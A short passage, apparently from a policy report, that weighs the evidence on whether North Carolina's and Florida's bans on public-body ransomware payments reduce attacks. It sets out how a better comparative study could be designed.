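No published study seems to compare attack rates before and after any of these bans. In 2022, StateScoop called the North Carolina and Florida laws "brand-new, untested tools". A simple comparison of figures since then would be misleading. Florida introduced stricter reporting along with its ban, so recorded attacks could rise even if actual attacks fell. *The State of Ransomware in State and Local Government 2024* (Mahendru, 2024), a survey of 270 computing and security managers for the security company Sophos, found that attack rates on state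 and local governments had fallen. A fall in North Carolina might therefore have nothing to do with its law.

A better study would compare public bodies in a state that introduced a ban with similar bodies in a neighbouring state, and with private firms in both. Britain's reporting duty could help show whether attacks move from public bodies to businesses, but only if it starts well before the ban, so that there is a record of how many businesses the gangs were already attacking.
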